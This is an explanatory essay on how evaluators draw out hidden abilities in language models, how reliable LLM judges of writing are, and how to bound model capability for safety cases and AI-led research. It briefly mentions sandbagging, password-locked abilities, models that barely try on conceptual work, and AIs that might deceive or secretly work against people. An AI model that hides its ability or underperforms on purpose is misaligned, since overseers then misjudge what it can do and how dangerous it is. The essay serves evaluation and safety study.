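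Unlocking a model's hidden ability can also take more data if the lock was there from the start of training. In a toy experiment with very small models, those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired the lock later, though they did eventually unlock.

Reinforcement learning also can only reward what a model already tries. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a real second draft. A group of 16 attempts will then contain one only about 1.6% of the time, so training will rarely reinforce second drafts, even if they help. Someone would first have to make revision more common with a prompt or examples, much as Liu and colleagues did before starting reinforcement learning.

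In one respect a habit should be easier to overcome. Nobody can guess a password, but any user can ask for a second draft.

Greenblatt and colleagues could also count correct answers, or at least compare an explanation with a known one, but a similar experiment on stories requires a judge.

### How often judges pick the better text

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes WritingPreferenceBench, which tests judges on differences in quality that have little to do with mistakes. The benchmark has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, all written by twenty language models. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the request, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least one point, at least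 two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, and the lengths were not too different.

A judge that guesses will choose the annotators' favourite half the time.

| Kind of judge | Number tested | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest for one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that only output a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Reward models that reason before choosing | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% and 81.8% |
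| General language models used as judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |

In *Beyond Correctness*, the three reward models that reason have an average accuracy of about 65% across both languages. The paper's summary gives their accuracy as 81.8%, but that is one model's score in English.

General models that reason before answering were no better at judging writing than those that don't. OpenAI's o3 chose correctly 48.1% of the time in English, compared with 68.7% for Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason first. The best reward model did write out its reasoning, but its developers had also trained it to judge. Longer thinking alone seems to do little to improve a model's judgment of writing, just as it did little to improve writing scores.

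The test has some problems that don't show in the averages. One of the four reward models in the first row was built to grade mathematics. Two models in that row have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. Some genres also seem to have very few pairs. The Chinese poetry scores are nearly all multiples of one eleventh, so a single pair may move a score by nine points. The benchmark also covers much more than fiction, including meeting minutes, CVs and product manuals.

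Accuracy on pairs can be converted into ρ, the correlation between a judge's scores and quality. If both follow a joint normal distribution and the pairs are random:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

An accuracy of 53.9% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.12, 68.7% to 0.55 and 81.8% to 0.84. These values are rough because the pairs were not random. Requiring a clear difference in score made the pairs easier to judge, and removing texts with plain errors made them harder. ρ could be lower for choosing among one model's drafts, because those drafts tend to resemble one another.

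### Advertising professionals and their artificial counterparts

A test in marketing also found weak agreement between people and LLM judges. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people who work in advertising and marketing to compare very short insights and campaign ideas that 16 models had written for 100 brands. The participants made 11,012 comparisons without knowing which model had written which idea. Three LLM judges then compared the same pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie.

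The researchers ranked the models by the people's choices and by each judge's choices. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, its instructions and the kind of idea. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and a correlation of about 0 means there is no relation.

The instructions made a large difference in one case. When GPT-4o judged insights of under ten words, its correlation with the human ranking was 0.17 with instructions that followed an advertising agency's brief and 0.52 with instructions that described a balance of creativity and craft. If that difference isn't due to chance, the first instructions underelicited GPT-4o's ability as a judge.

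Some of the disagreement may come from the human ranking. The models were so close that the best would beat the worst in only 61% of comparisons. With gaps that small, chance differences in who judged which comparisons can change the order, so even a perfect judge might not reproduce the ranking. Preferences also differed by country, with American participants favouring o3 and British and Australian participants ranking it lower.

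The judges in both benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025. Newer judges may match human choices more often, but an evaluator needs to check this on a sample before assuming it.

### How a poor judge hides a gap or invents one

Suppose a revision prompt improves a model's stories by half a standard deviation. A perfect judge would prefer the revised story about 64% of the time, and about 50 pairs would be enough for that rate to differ from 50% by twice its standard error. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.12 with true quality would prefer it 51.7% of the time, and the same test would need about 3,500 pairs. An experimenter who stops after 200 pairs will probably report that the prompt has no effect.

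If the prompt makes the stories longer but no better, and the judge's bias toward length raises their scores by 0.4 standard deviations, the judge will prefer the new stories 61% of the time. Collecting more comparisons will make this false result look more certain without correcting it.

A much larger error appears when the same judge both chooses a draft and scores it. The judge's favourite of 16 independent drafts scores 1.77 standard deviations above the average on that judge's scale. If the judge's scores correlate with true quality at ρ = 0.12, the draft's true quality is only about 0.21 standard deviations above the average. Almost nine tenths of the apparent elicitation gap would then come from using the same judge for both steps.

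Trying many methods also exaggerates the elicitation gap, even with an unbiased judge. If ten prompts are equally good and each average score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Because the gap compares the best method with the default, those 3 points would look like hidden ability. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the best prompt on one set of requests and scoring it on another.

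### Bounding what a model could do

When evaluators can't measure a model's best performance on a task whose quality is hard to judge, they can try to estimate an upper limit. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant proposed basing this limit on tasks with checkable results, where reinforcement learning has probably drawn out most of the easily reached ability. Evaluators could assume that, with better elicitation, the model would do as well on hard-to-check tasks. For example, if a model can finish programming projects that take a skilled person a day, they would plan for a model that can do a day's work on strategy or research. The participant conceded that finding the right comparison isn't trivial.

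This assumption is meant to err towards overestimating the model's ability, which makes sense when an underestimate would be dangerous. It is less useful to a publisher who wants to know how good its stories will be.

The main objection is that judgement and taste may not transfer from tasks with right answers. Thinking helped models far more with mathematics than with writing, and models that reason were no better than others at choosing the better text. Skill may carry over poorly even between two kinds of creative work. Bhat and colleagues also gave the models general creativity tests, such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube. Originality on three of these tests correlated only weakly with the professionals' ranking (0.33, 0.13 and 0.20). But GPT-4o scored the originality, so its weaknesses as a judge may partly explain the weak correlations.

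If taste doesn't transfer, the proposed upper limit will be much too high, but it will still hold unless a model is better at the hard-to-judge task than at the tasks it was trained on with reinforcement learning. That is possible for prose, because pretraining includes enormous amounts of it.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart. In the same discussion, another participant noted that models running a simulated vending business make mistakes they rarely make when programming. The participant blamed a lack of elicitation, since developers put far more work into programming tools. Someone else replied that models are also generally worse at using computers through a screen than at programming, so the comparison proves little. A critic added that a rough limit isn't enough for high-quality assurance, because evaluators can't know what their methods are missing.

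To claim that a model can't do something dangerous, a developer needs more than a rough limit on its ability. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a model can't help with a cyber attack rests on several smaller claims. The model must have scored below a threshold on hacking exercises, the exercises must represent real attacks, and the evaluators must have elicited as much of the model's ability as the type of attacker requires. If they elicited less, a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

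Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators document their elicitation work and have independent reviewers read that record along with transcripts of individual runs. Evaluators should also track the techniques others use on similar models. An attacker might still have better training data than the evaluators or keep an improvement secret, and a lower danger threshold can leave a margin for this risk.

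The hacking exercises suit this approach because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Evaluators can examine each failure, fix those caused by a clumsy prompt or a missing tool, and stop when only the model's own limitations seem to remain. When a story is dull or a research plan is weak, they may not know which failures to fix.

Goemans and colleagues also assume, without offering evidence, that underelicitation comes only from evaluators not being rigorous enough or from sandbagging. The Ancient Greek challenge, where people worked hard but couldn't recognise a correct answer, doesn't fit either explanation well.

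### Handing research to AI

An unnoticed elicitation gap could be harmful if developers rely on AI for research that people can't check. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt considers letting AIs do virtually all the work of building safe successors, including making the strategic decisions. He sets aside the danger that the AIs secretly work against people. They would still have to do well on confusing conceptual questions for which feedback is poor or absent. Greenblatt later complained that models barely try on this kind of work.

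He expects companies to fix such problems on short tasks whose results are easy to check, because customers will demand it. Problems that appear only on long, hard-to-check work may remain.

Greenblatt wants developers to hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, since he thinks more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to deceive. Underelicitation makes this harder because if a model uses only part of its ability on conceptual research, developers may have to wait for a more capable and riskier model to do the same work.

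He acknowledges that it is often unclear whether an AI failed to apply an ability or never had it, but some methods would help in either case. He plans to build tests of the AIs' behaviour and improve their performance on those tests. Most of the time he would use tests that take few resources, with occasional use of more accurate tests that take more. He expects this to provide useful guidance but not high assurance, because the tests have to predict how the AIs will do on tasks that nobody could have checked.

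Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, explain why such tests might mislead. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as confirming that a photograph contains a bus, but others are hard because people systematically misjudge the results. Their examples come from research on whether an AI is safe, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about how the AI will behave outside the laboratory.

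Blinded readers can show whether people like a model's stories better after more elicitation, because a reader can't be mistaken about enjoying a story. Blinded review can't establish whether the model's research became more accurate, since a reviewer who finds a safety argument convincing may well be wrong about whether it is sound.

Combining evidence is another task that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that an AI is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Copies of one AI share their training, so their mistakes are likely to be more alike than those of different people.

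Training on human approval can make the remaining mistakes harder to find, because it removes the ones that reviewers notice. Choosing the most convincing of many drafts could do the same. If reviewers approve more of a model's research after better elicitation, the research might have improved, or its errors might be harder to see.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that human feedback isn't enough for these tasks and discuss two alternatives. Developers could train AIs on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill transfers, which the bounding proposal also assumes. Or they could divide a hard judgement into parts that people can check, as Ought suggested, but existing ways of doing this lack a good method for combining evidence whose errors are related.

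### What an evaluation report should state

A score is hard to interpret without an account of how the evaluators got it. For a task whose quality is hard to judge, the report should state:

- The default score, with the exact prompt, the tools available and the setting for how much the model thinks.
- Every method the evaluators tried, including those that failed, and any knowledge or taste that a method supplied. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of a translation prompt that contains a French dictionary, which wouldn't show that the model knows French.
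- The budget in money, computing power and staff time, and whether the results were still improving when the evaluators stopped.
- The number of requests and the number of samples for each request, with the spread of the scores as well as the average.
- Who or what selected the samples, and whether the same person or model also scored them.
- A comparison by people who don't know which method produced which text, using requests that played no part in choosing the method. The report should describe these people and how often they agreed. For research, it should add results on similar questions whose answers are known, because experts can agree on a wrong answer.

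In a hypothetical report on short stories, the model's default stories win 22% of blinded comparisons with a fixed set of published ones. The evaluators try six elicitation methods and use separate requests to choose the best, which wins 34%. This method has the model write eight drafts and pick its favourite. It costs $3 per story and takes two weeks of staff time. When an editor picks from the same drafts instead, the stories win 45%. Experienced readers judge 400 pairs for each of the three results.

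A publisher could conclude from this that the elicitation gap is about 12 points when the model works alone within that budget. The editor's choices add another 11 points, so the model was writing better stories than the ones it picked.
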